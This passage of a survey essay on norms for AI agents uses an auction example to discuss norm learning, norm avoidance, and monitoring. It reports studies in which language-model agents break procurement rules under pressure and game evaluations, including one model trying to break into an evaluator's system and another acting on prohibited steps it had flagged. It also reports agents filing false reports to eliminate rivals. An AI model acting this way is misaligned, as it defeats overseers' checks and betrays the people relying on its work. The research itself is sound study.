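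The retailer would have to make that distinction itself. A norm in ν-BDI's format includes no sanction. In N-2APL and the earthquake planner, each norm has a penalty, but a €50 fine looks the same whether the auction house means it as a punishment for paying late or as the price of an extra day.

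## Agents that learn norms or read them as text

Many newer agents have neither the explicit goals nor the plan library that designs for BDI agents rely on. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has a policy, which maps each state to an action, and a language-model agent has a trained network and the text it is given. A designer cannot suppress the plan Peek in either, because neither stores it as a separate plan. Norms have to influence such agents through rewards during training, the behaviour of other agents, or instructions in ordinary language.

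### Norms as rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually learns the policy that earns the most reward in the long run. The simplest way to teach it a norm is to reduce the reward whenever it breaks the norm. Suppose a buying agent's reward is the profit on each lot, and the designer subtracts 30 each time the agent reads a sealed bid. The agent learns to leave the bids alone if reading one adds 20 to the profit on average, but learns to read them if it adds 40.

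A ν-BDI agent also weighs gains against penalties, but a learning agent does so during training, and its finished policy contains no penalty that anyone could look up. Knoks and Slavkovik note that an agent trained on human feedback cannot really justify its decisions beyond the uninformative "it maximized the reward".

The designer can penalise states as easily as actions, and so can also discourage price-fixing agreements. However, there is no goal to check before the agent acts. An agent rewarded for low prices might learn to keep its bids down whenever its rivals do, without anything in its policy that an auditor could recognise as an aim.

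### Learning from public sanctions

Penalties of this kind also require the designer to know the norms in advance. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) wanted agents to learn norms from one another's punishments instead. In their simulations, an agent can "zap" another agent within range. The first zap freezes the victim for 25 time steps and marks it. A second zap while the mark lasts removes the victim for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score.

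Every agent can see a public record of these encounters, including those in which an agent could have zapped another but did not. Each agent trains its own classifier on the record to predict from an image of the scene whether the group would punish. It receives a small bonus for zapping where the classifier predicts punishment and a penalty, usually twice as large, for zapping where it does not. The agent gets no direct reward for complying, but it learns to comply because being zapped reduces its reward.

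The agents play two games. In one, they plant and eat berries of three colours. Berries of a given colour grow faster the more of them there are, so the group does best by planting only one colour. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green, and all of them prefer eating to planting. In the other game, apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. In both games, an agent takes on the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned and turns grey after eating, so the others can see who has been working and at what.

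Vinitsky and colleagues compared these agents with agents that used a standard learning algorithm without the classifier. Groups with the classifier earned more in both games and were better at settling on a single colour or kind of pollution. They zapped about as often as the other groups in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from a change in what the agents punished.

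Some groups settled on a norm favoring blue berries, which no agent prefers, because early chance patterns of planting and punishment reinforced themselves. The classifier had to stop learning after a fixed period, because when it continued, the group's earnings rose early and then fell. This may be because once nobody does the forbidden thing, the record contains no new examples of it, and the classifier stops labeling it as forbidden.

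Under these norms, eating berries is always a permitted goal, and the group punishes only certain ways of pursuing it, such as planting the wrong colour or leaving the planting to others. The results do not show that any agent's goals changed, since an agent that has adopted the norm of planting red behaves just like one that plants red to avoid being zapped.

The classifier needs a visible trace of what an agent has done, which the colours provide. In the auction, bidders could learn this way that late withdrawals attract complaints, because everybody sees a withdrawal. They could not learn that reading a sealed bid is forbidden, because they would see only a winning bid of €281.

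### Inferring rules from behaviour

An agent may also be able to work out a norm without seeing any punishment, if others regularly pass up something they would be expected to want. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built agents that reason this way. Each agent assumes the others share a set of norms and mostly comply with them. It starts with a list of candidate rules, gives each a low probability, and updates the probabilities as it watches the others act.

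Suppose a new buying agent is unsure whether the auction has an unwritten rule against bidding in the last minute. It initially gives the rule a probability of 10 per cent. It estimates that a bidder with an interest in the lot would bid in the last minute half the time if there were no rule, and 5 per cent of the time if there were one. Each time such a bidder holds back, the odds of the rule increase by a factor of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. After nine such cases in a row, the probability is about 97 per cent. A single late bid then divides the odds by ten and lowers the probability to about 78 per cent.

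Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's system uses planning to calculate likelihoods. The learner works out how valuable each action would be to another agent if a given rule were in force, and assumes the agent is more likely to take more valuable actions. To keep the calculation manageable, it evaluates each candidate rule as if it were the only norm. Once a rule's probability is high enough, the learner complies with it. It pursues rewards within the prohibitions it has learned, and when an obligation becomes active, it switches to planning how to fulfil it. The learned norms are explicit rules, much like those of a BDI agent.

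In the test environment, agents gather apples beside a river that gets dirty unless somebody cleans it. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including a duty on cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30 per cent polluted. A fourth agent watched them and chose among 68 candidate norms. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learned from reward alone had needed millions. It had trouble learning that farmers must pay cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase their cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that no such duty existed.

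The learner also accepted too many norms. By the end, it had recognised 83 per cent of the norms in force, on average, but only 32 per cent of the norms it accepted were actually in force. In some runs it decided that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent polluted. The experienced agents never let the river get that dirty, so they had never moved under those conditions. The candidate norms also overlapped, and the learner judged each one separately, so accepting one did not make it more doubtful about a similar one.

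Groups that followed all five norms collected more apples and kept more of their fields productive than groups with no norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then tested what happened when agents were replaced over time with newcomers that knew no norms. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even when agents lived for 600. This may be partly because agents reconsidered which norms to follow every ten steps and often abandoned an obligation halfway through. In another experiment, three agents that began with no norms converged on a shared set without any punishment, though many of those norms served no purpose.

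These results also concern means, since the agents want only apples and the prohibitions restrict how they get them. The method cannot discover what other agents want, because it takes their desires as given. Suppose a rival in the auction never bids late because it doesn't want the lots that attract late bids. A learner that wrongly assumes the rival wants them will mistake its lack of late bids for obedience. The agents also comply because their designers made them averse to violating any norm they believe in. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say that sanctions would be needed where designers do not control the agents' motives, as in an open auction.

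More recent work has combined learning with explicit rules in other ways. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggested that a language model could judge whether behaviour complies with a norm written in ordinary language, and the judge in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* works this way. Other researchers have used a program that reasons about norms to supervise a reinforcement learner, or asked language models to infer a group's rules.

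### Norm avoidance

One of the supervised designs, described in Alcaraz's *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), is a learning agent whose advisers argue for and against applying a norm in the current situation. A norm is "defeated" when an exception to it applies. While testing this design, Alcaraz noticed agents arranging for norms to be defeated so that they no longer had to comply. Deontic logicians had already studied this problem in the 1990s. Alcaraz calls it norm avoidance and compares it with people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners were allowed out for walks.

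Earlier research used a version of Pac-Man in which the player must not eat ghosts, except that in self-defence it may eat an orange ghost next to it. Eating ghosts earns points, so a learning agent has a reason to seek out orange ghosts and stand beside them. An agent that does this never violates the norm, but it eats ghosts it could have avoided.

The auction house could create the same problem. Suppose it allows bidders to inspect the bids on a lot while a complaint about that lot is open. A buying agent files a groundless complaint about lot 7, reads the rival's bid of €280 and bids €281. Because the complaint is open, reading the bid is no longer an illegitimate action, so by the definitions given earlier the agent has done nothing wrong.

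Alcaraz's definition applies to a single step that does what the norm forbids at a time when the norm is defeated. Such a step is acceptable in two kinds of case:

- Something outside the agent's control defeated the norm, and the agent has no way to reach its goal that complies with the norm.
- The agent defeated the norm itself, but did so on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no other compliant path would have left the norm in force.

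Otherwise the step is norm avoidance. The formal wording seems to require both conditions at once, which would be odd because they describe different causes. Alcaraz's explanation supports the reading given here. An agent should not be responsible for defeating a norm it then ignores, unless it had a legitimate reason. Even when it is not responsible, it should comply if it can.

The groundless complaint fails this test, because the agent defeated the norm and could have estimated the rival's bid instead of reading it. If another bidder had filed the complaint, reading the bid would still count as avoidance as long as the agent could have estimated it.

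The proposed remedy has the agent learn several values for each action besides the expected reward. Two of them depend on whether the agent does what the norm forbids (C) and whether the norm is defeated (D), each scored −1 for yes and 0 for no. A violation is V = min(0, C − D).

| Behaviour | C | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the bid with no complaint open | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Reads the bid with a complaint open | −1 | −1 | 0 |
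| Does not read the bid, complaint open | 0 | −1 | 0 |

An agent that learns to avoid only violations has a reason to prefer the second row to the third, because reading the bid is profitable. Alcaraz therefore adds a test of responsibility. An agent is responsible for defeating a norm if it had another available action that was less likely to defeat the norm. The program records this, and a separate value falls if a responsible agent does the forbidden thing. Filing the complaint makes the agent responsible, so reading the bid afterwards lowers this value even though V is still 0. Alcaraz proposes several ways of combining the values to choose an action.

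Responsibility in this sense does not depend on motive. An agent that complains because lot 7 really is damaged could also have chosen not to complain, so it too is responsible for defeating the norm. To excuse it, the designer has to list "get the damage dealt with" among the agent's goals, so that the program can count the complaint as a step towards a legitimate goal. Another value measures how many of the listed goals an action is likely to achieve.

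Norm avoidance is a problem of means, because the agent's goal of winning the lot cheaply is permitted. The designer supplies the agent's goals, so the remedy does not reveal them. Alcaraz argues that this makes the problem easier for machines than for people, because artificial agents cannot have insincere intentions, while a person can falsely claim to have wanted a dog all along. That argument is reasonable for a learner with a fixed list of objectives, but less so for language-model agents, because what they say about themselves does not always match what they do.

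### Rules in the prompt

A language-model agent can receive a norm as a sentence in its instructions. In the experiment closest to the auction, *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models in the role of a company's purchasing assistant. The assistant's instructions were to keep costs down and get reasonable delivery times. An employee asked it to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. For purchases over $1,000, a regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. Three uncertified suppliers charged between $2,800 and $3,100, while the two certified ones charged $5,200 and $5,800 and delivered more slowly.

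The researchers stated the regulation as a command, as a neutral report that the state had enacted it, or as an optional rule. They also varied the information the assistant had about enforcement, from none to a "likely" audit with a $7,200 fine. Each model answered each version 25 times. The percentages below show how often five of the models chose a certified supplier.

| Model | Command, no fine mentioned | Neutral report, no fine mentioned | Command, small fine | Optional rule, large fine |
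|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 60 | 100 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 40 | 34 | 18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 32 | 48 | 48 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 19 | 62 | 27 |

Averaged over all the wordings and fines, the models' compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent. These averages include the optional version, in which the assistant could still use any supplier. Choosing an uncertified supplier was allowed in that version, so the averages exaggerate how often the models broke a rule. The command with no fine is a fairer test of obedience, and ten of the twelve models obeyed it every time.

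More surprisingly, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent when the assistant learned that the fine was $2,400 and an audit was unlikely. Compliance returned to 100 per cent when the fine was large. Okamoto and colleagues put the expected cost of the small fine at about $480, while the cheapest uncertified supplier saved the company $2,400. They compare the result with a study of day-care centres, where a fine for late collection led to more lateness because parents treated it as a price. But five of the twelve models still complied every time when given both the command and the small fine. Weak enforcement may also explain part of the drop, because the experiment introduced the fine together with the news that audits were unlikely.

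Most of these models were most obedient when nobody mentioned a sanction. An N-2APL agent would do the opposite, since it ignores norms without sanctions. Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the size of fines out of the instructions for models that react like Gemini.

Pressure from people in the company had larger effects. With the neutral wording and the small fine, an employee's claim of an urgent deadline reduced compliance to 9 per cent or less in every model. Adding an instruction to follow all applicable laws "regardless of user request" returned only Qwen 3.5 Flash to 100 per cent under the same pressure, and three other models stayed at zero. News that another company had been fined raised Grok's compliance from 8 to 92 per cent.

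The researchers classified 6,743 cases in which a model chose an uncertified supplier. In 96 per cent of them, the model gave an explanation that referred to the regulation. The models had therefore usually noticed the rule they broke, though a written explanation does not prove that a model made its choice for the reason it gave.

This experiment tests whether models will use a forbidden means, an uncertified supplier, to reach a permitted goal, buying toner cheaply. It cannot show whether a model has its own goal of saving money, because saving money was part of its instructions. None of the tasks had an illegal goal, so a model that followed the supplier rule every time might still agree to fix prices.

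### Unwritten rules

A community may also expect newcomers to follow rules that nobody states. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can work these out. A newcomer and two established agents answered difficult exam questions, and could improve their answers by sharing their reasoning. The established agents shared theirs with the newcomer only if its message followed a hidden rule. Otherwise they replied "No response." The 48 rules were arbitrary so that the models could not know them from training. One required a smiley face, and another required the invented word "drendal" in place of "and".

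A newcomer agent with only a memory of the last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the rules, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet. It did better with an added component that used a language model to edit its messages before it sent them. The most successful of these components rewrote the newcomer's message to resemble those of the established agents, without trying to state the rule. With it, the newcomer followed the rule about 61 per cent of the time. Rules requiring a small insertion, such as a symbol, were the easiest. Rules requiring a word to appear an exact number of times were among the hardest, with a success rate of 17 per cent.

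The researchers then gave each established agent some habits of its own that the group did not enforce. Newcomers that followed the rule better also copied more of these habits. In one case the rule only required a certain symbol, but the component concluded that every message also needed a second symbol, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Components that compared accepted messages with rejected ones copied the habits somewhat less, but still copied some of them.

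The newcomer kept copying even when this hurt its performance. In a further test, it had a 200-word limit, and some of the habits were long, such as opening with a sonnet. Accuracy and rule-following both dropped sharply, and the best model lost more than half of each. Children also copy pointless actions, but Wynn and colleagues cite evidence that they do so less when copying has a downside.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner made a similar mistake when it interpreted a side effect of clean rivers as a ban on moving. In both cases, the learner failed to distinguish a norm from a regularity that accompanied it. A buying agent with this weakness might see one successful rival always bid in the last minute and another always bid in round numbers, and conclude that the auction house requires both.

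All of the hidden rules concern the form of a message, so this experiment is also about means. A newcomer that broke a rule usually could not identify or apply it, so most of these violations were not disobedience. The experiment therefore does not show whether an agent would comply with a rule it understood, or what it would want if it did not need the other agents' help.

### Cheating on assigned tasks

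Other tests check whether agents take forbidden shortcuts in ordinary work. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies the measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to check. The shortcuts in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) include skipping verification steps, tampering with the functions that evaluate the work, and inferring answers from information stored alongside the task.

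In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for current models in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the highest rates, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

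Gray Swan says models cheat because a reward for passing a check can teach them to pass it without doing the task. The company recommends aiming for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents have many opportunities to cheat in a day's work. At 0.8 per cent, an agent with 1,000 opportunities would cheat about eight times. The wide range of rates suggests that models can become more capable without cheating heavily. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It found no clear relationship between capability and attempts to cheat, and attributed the differences largely to how developers train their models.

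AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to a goal through an action that is outside a task's scope or against its rules. This is very close to the definition of an illegitimate action. Its tests asked models to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated computer system within set limits. Every model it examined sometimes tried to exceed those limits. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out.

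Researchers disagree about what such behaviour shows about an agent's goals. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models, observed that models knew their behaviour was not what users intended and disavowed cheating when asked. It concluded that the models seemed misaligned with the user's goals. AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intention to deceive. The models it tested called their cheating wrong less than half the time, and it says some may have misunderstood the rules.

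METR's observation is good evidence against simple misunderstanding in the cases it describes, but at least two explanations remain. The agent may want to complete the task and be careless about how, or it may want a high score and have no interest in the task. Neither goal is illegal as defined earlier, because an agent can achieve either honestly. The illegal goal would be to get a high score without doing the work, and a cheating rate alone does not show that any model has that goal.

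One of AISI's tasks was impossible to solve because of a mistake in its set-up. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. Solving the task was a permitted goal with no lawful route, so the attempt shows how far the model would go when honest work could not succeed, but not whether it prefers cheating. A task that is as easy to do honestly as to cheat on would test that better, because an agent that only wanted to finish it would have no reason to cheat.

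## How violations are detected

Researchers who test agents for cheating can record everything an agent does, because they run the computers it works on. An auction house sees only what reaches its own server, such as bids, logins, requests to open files and notices from the bank. *Monitoring norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, 2018) surveys how an institution uses such records to decide whether an agent has violated a norm. It covers what monitoring is, what a monitor observes, who does the monitoring, and how.

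Monitoring means working out whether somebody is complying with the norms. If the auction house had the code of every buying agent, it could try to prove in advance that the agents would comply. The firms that wrote the agents keep their code private, so the auction house has to check behaviour while the auction runs or afterwards.

A monitor can observe states, such as who owns lot 7, or actions, such as a request to open a bid. It can be part of the agent's own program or separate from it. An external monitor can be a single central program or a group of programs that share the work. A central monitor is simpler, but if it fails, all monitoring stops. It is also a security risk because it gathers information in one place, which matters in an auction with sealed bids. A group can continue when one program fails, but its programs have to exchange messages and may detect a violation late.

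Researchers have given the least practical attention to how to monitor. Dastani and colleagues found that most designs for normative multi-agent systems include a monitor only as an abstract component, and that few researchers had built one.

### From event log to verdict

Suppose agent B12 wins lot 7 for €300 at noon on Tuesday and has 48 hours to pay. The monitor reads the log, uses the constitutive norms to translate each event into the rulebook's terms, and updates the payment norm.

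| Time | Event in the log | What it counts as | Payment norm for B12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 12:00 | the server opens the bids, and B12's €300 is the highest | winning lot 7 | active, due Thursday 12:00 |
| Wednesday 16:10 | the bank reports €280 from B12, marked "lot 7" | nothing, because only the full price counts as payment | active |
| Thursday 12:00 | the clock reaches the deadline | end of the payment period | violated |

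The monitor then writes a violation record. Akinkunmi and Babalola want it to include the norm's identifier and describe the situation in which the agent broke the norm. For B12, the record would state that it won lot 7 on Tuesday at noon and did not pay the full price within 48 hours, as the payment norm requires. An agent that has won three lots needs this detail to know which payment is missing. Slavkovik and colleagues also include an account of what happened and the evidence, such as logs and witness reports. Their record can also give the agent's reasons, which affect how the institution treats the violation.

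The monitor checks for violations in two steps. It first finds the norms that apply in the given circumstances, then finds which of those the agent has breached. If the circumstances turn out to be different, the monitor repeats both steps and stores the reason for the change. For example, the bank might report on Friday that B12 sent the other €20 on Wednesday but that the bank was slow to process it. If the rulebook counts a payment from the time the agent sends it, the monitor withdraws the violation, and an auditor can later see why.

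### Checking a norm with temporal logic

The deadline check needs very little memory. In the procedure that Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, give for an obligation, the monitor keeps a single yes-or-no flag. For the payment norm it works like this:

1. The flag starts off.
2. When the agent wins the lot, the monitor switches the flag on.
3. If the flag is on and the deadline arrives without payment, the monitor reports a violation.
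4. If the flag is on and the agent pays, the monitor switches it off.

A payment made exactly at the deadline is on time, because step 3 applies only if payment is missing. For a prohibition, the forbidden act and the deadline swap roles, so the act triggers the report and the deadline switches the flag off. Each lot and agent needs its own flag.

The same test can be written as a formula in past-time temporal logic, which adds operators about earlier states to ordinary logic. Y*p* means that *p* was true in the previous state. *p* S *q* means that *q* was true at some point and *p* has been true ever since. An agent has violated the payment norm if this formula is true in some state:

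deadline ∧ ¬paid ∧ ((Y(¬paid ∧ ¬deadline) S (won ∧ ¬paid ∧ ¬deadline)) ∨ won)

The first two parts mean the deadline has arrived and the agent is not paying now. The long bracket means the agent won earlier and neither a payment nor the deadline has come since. The final "won" covers an agent that wins exactly at the deadline. For B12, the whole formula becomes true on Thursday at noon. If B12 had paid in full on Wednesday, the formula would have stayed false.

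The formula defines "violation" exactly, so a designer can check the procedure against it. Software can also turn such a formula into an automaton, or finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them as events arrive. A machine for the payment norm could have four states: idle, owing, settled and violated. Winning moves it from idle to owing. From there, payment moves it to settled and the deadline moves it to violated. The verdict is inconclusive while the machine is in the owing state.

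Dastani and colleagues mention that a designer can label the machine's states with extra information to identify exactly which event caused a violation. But the machine can grow exponentially with the number of formulas and possible events. An auction house would probably do better with a small machine for each norm than with one for the whole rulebook.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

If the log records that B12 opened a rival's bid at 11:40, before the opening at noon, the monitor can establish an illegitimate action without knowing why B12 did it. A forbidden state can also leave direct evidence, such as a message in which two agents agree on a maximum bid. But a goal is internal to an agent, and as Dastani and colleagues point out, an agent's deliberation can be observed only through its actions. The auction house may still want to infer an illegal goal, to decide which agents to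 investigate or to apply a norm against serious proposals to fix prices.

Actions can be harder to detect than states. Dastani and colleagues note that research on agents has concentrated on monitoring states, perhaps because recognising an action is harder than sensing its result. A camera can easily show that a door is open but may not show who opened it. In the auction, actions are easier to detect because requests reach the server already labelled with an action and an account.

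The difficulty with goals is that the same action can serve a lawful goal and an unlawful one. Suppose agent A usually bids about €300 for drills but bids only €150 for lot 7, and agent B wins. A's retailer may have enough drills and want more only at a bargain price. Or A may belong to a price-fixing ring in which it is B's turn to win. Suppose 5 per cent of agents have the goal of keeping such a ring going, and they bid low 90 per cent of the time when it is another member's turn. Other agents bid low 30 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A has the illegal goal is

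P(illegal goal | low bid) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.045 / 0.33 ≈ 0.14

The low bid raises the probability that A is guilty from 5 to 14 per cent, so A is still probably innocent. Each further bid like it triples the odds, so after four in total the probability is 81 per cent.

This calculation treats an innocent agent's low bids as independent, which they may not be. Suppose another 10 per cent of agents work for retailers that restock in alternate weeks, and they also bid low 90 per cent of the time in the weeks when B wins. The remaining 85 per cent bid low 30 per cent of the time. After four low bids, the probability of an illegal goal is then only 31 per cent. More low bids cannot raise it above a third, because alternate-week buyers bid low as often as ring members do and there are twice as many of them.

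A different type of evidence could separate ring members from other agents. If 20 per cent of ring members send a message about taking turns, but only 0.1 per cent of other agents do, such a message raises the probability that its sender is a ring member from 31 to 99 per cent. Repeated behaviour is therefore useful evidence mainly when innocent agents would behave differently.

An agent's plans would be even better evidence. If the retailer allows an inspection, the auditor can look for an agreement with rivals among a BDI agent's intentions. A language-model agent may write out its reasoning, but this is less reliable. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated agents could report each other for breaking norms, and the researchers had trained some of them on bad advice or insecure code. Only the agents trained this way wrote about using reports to eliminate competitors. The researchers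 think more agents had this aim than wrote about it, because an agent need not write down its purpose.

When the agents competed for users, those trained on bad data filed many false reports, since removing any rival helped them. When they shared a lake, their reports were mostly accurate, and they had a selfish reason to report whoever was taking too many fish. Comparing the two settings suggests that they were using reports strategically, although no single report could have shown this.

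### False alarms, missed violations and undecided cases

Even a norm about actions can be hard to check if the log is incomplete. Suppose the log shows that B12 opened a rival's bid between 11:50 and 12:10, but not exactly when. The auction house opened the bids at noon, so B12 may or may not have broken the rule.

*Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) describes a monitor by the set of histories it treats as possible after observing what happened. If every history in the set breaks the norm, the monitor reports a violation. If none does, it reports compliance. Otherwise it is undecided, as in the case of B12. A monitor is sound if every violation it reports is real, and complete if it reports every real violation.

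If the set of possible histories always includes the true one, the monitor cannot raise a false alarm, because a violation found in every possible history must also be in the true one. It can still leave real violations undecided. False alarms come from observations that wrongly rule out the true history. For example, the server might attribute a request to B12 when another agent on the same network sent it.

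Combining monitors can resolve undecided cases. Suppose the warehouse must release a lot if its winner has paid and must keep it otherwise. One monitor detects only payments and another detects only releases, so neither can ever determine alone whether the warehouse has complied. Together they can decide every case, because each rules out histories that the other cannot.

A monitor may also infer an action it did not see. In an example from *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015), two robots enter an occupied office through unmonitored corridors. The monitor sees only a third robot, in a monitored corridor, and detects no violation. If it later finds one of the first two in the office and knows where that robot started, it may work out that the robot must have entered.

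A monitor may be unable to detect every violation of a norm. Alechina and colleagues, in their work on imperfect monitors, give the example of a 60 mph speed limit and a camera that can only tell whether a car is going faster than 70. If cars travel at 60, 70 or 80 mph, the camera detects the violation at 80 but cannot distinguish the lawful 60 from the unlawful 70. They propose replacing the ideal norm with one the camera can check, chosen so that as few violations as possible go undetected. In this example, the replacement is a ban on driving faster than 70.

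The auction house makes a similar substitution when it forbids agents from reading sealed bids instead of from knowing them. An agent that learns a bid from a careless employee then escapes detection. Other norms depend only on visible facts but take too much computation to check. With 20 bidders, more than a million groups could be taking turns to win, so the monitor cannot thoroughly test them all after every lot.

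### The cost of observation

Better observation usually costs money, so an institution has to choose what to observe. *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems* (Criado, 2018) illustrates this with a smart home. Residents must not turn the thermostat up or down, and must not open a window while the air conditioner is on. Equipment that monitors the air conditioner and thermostat costs 5, and a window sensor costs 1. The budget is 5, which is not enough for both.

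The owner first chooses the window sensor because it is cheaper. It shows when somebody opens a window but not whether the air conditioner is on, so it cannot establish any of these violations on its own. The more expensive equipment covers both thermostat rules but not the window rule. Criado's program therefore selects equipment by both its cost and its value for detecting violations and compliance. In simulations, it detected more than other methods that were fast enough to be practical, and slightly less than methods that find the best selection but take too long on large problems. Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, in *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, study the same kind of choice for monitors that each see part of the environment.

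The institution also has to decide how often to check. *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information* (Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes, 2014) measures monitoring intensity by the probability *p* of detecting a violation. In its example, an agent gains 0.5 if it parks illegally without detection and loses 1 if the monitor catches it. The average value of parking illegally is 0.5(1 − *p*) − *p*, or 0.5 − 1.5*p*, so the agent no longer gains from it once *p* reaches one third.

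The agents have to learn *p*. The researchers trained eleven agents at monitoring intensities from 0 to 1 and then moved them all to an intensity of 0.5. Agents that had learned to expect less monitoring received more sanctions than they expected, so they could tell that they were wrong. Agents that had learned to expect more monitoring had no such signal, because an agent that never parks illegally can't find out how rarely it would be caught.

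Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest that an institution could exploit this by monitoring newcomers closely and relaxing once they have learned to comply. An auction house might check every login in an agent's first month and one in five after that. The idea is untested outside this small example, and it would work less well if one firm runs many buying agents and pools what they learn. It also conflicts with Alechina and colleagues' point that agents need to know which norms are actually in force to make rational decisions, which is one reason they give for working out which norms a monitor can check.

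### Agents that monitor each other

An institution can save on equipment by asking agents to monitor each other, but the agents need a reason to make the effort. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and Kash, 2016) proposes paying them in tokens. Fees for using the system fund the payments, because fines are hard to collect from agents that can leave and return under another name. Depending on the case, the mechanism can lead to an equilibrium in which nobody violates a norm, or make the probability of a violation as small as the designer likes. The results hold in simulations with as few as 1,000 agents.

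However, an agent may have other reasons to report its rivals. In two of the three environments in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, false reports from the agents trained on bad data made a simple reporting system useless, because the system acted on every report and penalized compliant agents almost as often as violators.

To address this, the researchers estimate how reliable each reporter is. An agent with *v* confirmed reports and *f* rejected ones has a reliability of (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*), so a newcomer starts at 2/3. A language model investigates a suspect once the reliabilities of the agents reporting it add up to at least 2/3. A newcomer's first report is therefore enough to trigger an investigation, but an agent with two rejected reports and none confirmed has a reliability of only 0.4, so other agents must report the same suspect too.

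A dishonest agent can maintain this score by mixing true reports with false ones. In a stricter version, each rejected report counts more than the one before, so an agent that keeps filing false reports eventually loses its influence, while one honest mistake has less effect. This version ranked first or second among five mechanisms in 11 of 12 test settings.

### Language models as monitors

A language model can read norms and events in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate every rule into logic. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on 80 computer-generated stories about a family at home. Each story listed between 6 and 30 events, such as people moving objects or entering rooms. The models had to say whether anyone had broken each of ten norms, and the researchers compared their answers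 with the majority view of three people.

| Model | Accuracy on all norms (%) | Prohibitions (%) | Obligations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86 | 90 | 83 |
| Mixtral | 81 | 87 | 74 |
| Llama 2 | 58 | 69 | 48 |

GPT-4's score of 86 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "no violation" would have scored about 79 per cent. GPT-4 missed 51 per cent of the violations and raised false alarms in 4 per cent of the other cases, and these figures imply that only about a fifth of the cases were violations. Some of the misses may have been cases in which GPT-4 answered "cannot be determined", which the researchers counted as "no".

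All three models did better on prohibitions than on obligations. He et al. suggest that the models' training data may contain more prohibitions. Another possible reason is that breaking a prohibition usually produces an event in the story, whereas breaching an obligation may appear only as the absence of one.

GPT-4 was right every time about the rule against entering an occupied bathroom, but only 63 per cent of the time about keeping fruit and vegetables in the refrigerator. Llama 2 sometimes added crawl spaces to rooms such as the kitchen, though the stories did not mention them. In early trials, models got people's locations wrong or added extra people to the house. The researchers had to add instructions that nobody else was there and that events not in the story had not happened. An auction house would similarly have to tell a model whether the auction log is complete.

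These are old models, and a more recent comparison gives better results, though it has no human verdicts to check against. The main judge in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, GPT-5 mini, reached the same verdict as a more expensive judge based on GPT-5.4 for 81 to 89 per cent of the agents, depending on the environment. Where they disagreed, the cheaper judge more often missed violations than reported false ones. Neither study tested whether a model can infer an illegal goal from behaviour that breaks no rule.

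False alarms become a serious problem when violations are rare. Suppose a model checks 10,000 conversations between buying agents, of which 10 involve price-fixing. With GPT-4's error rates from the household stories, it would catch about 5 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 400 others. Only about one in 80 flagged conversations would involve price-fixing, so the auction house could not sensibly fine agents based on the model's flags alone.

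One solution is to have a person check the alarms. Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield (2020), in *Norm violation in online communities*, describe a program on the programming site Stack Overflow that flags abusive comments for human moderators, who can leave a comment in place, delete it or ask its author to remove it. The program flagged 56,382 comments between May 2016 and January 2020. In the auction, a similar review could clear most of the 400 innocent conversations, but it would not find the 5 cases of price-fixing that the model missed.

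## Prevention, sanctions and deterrence

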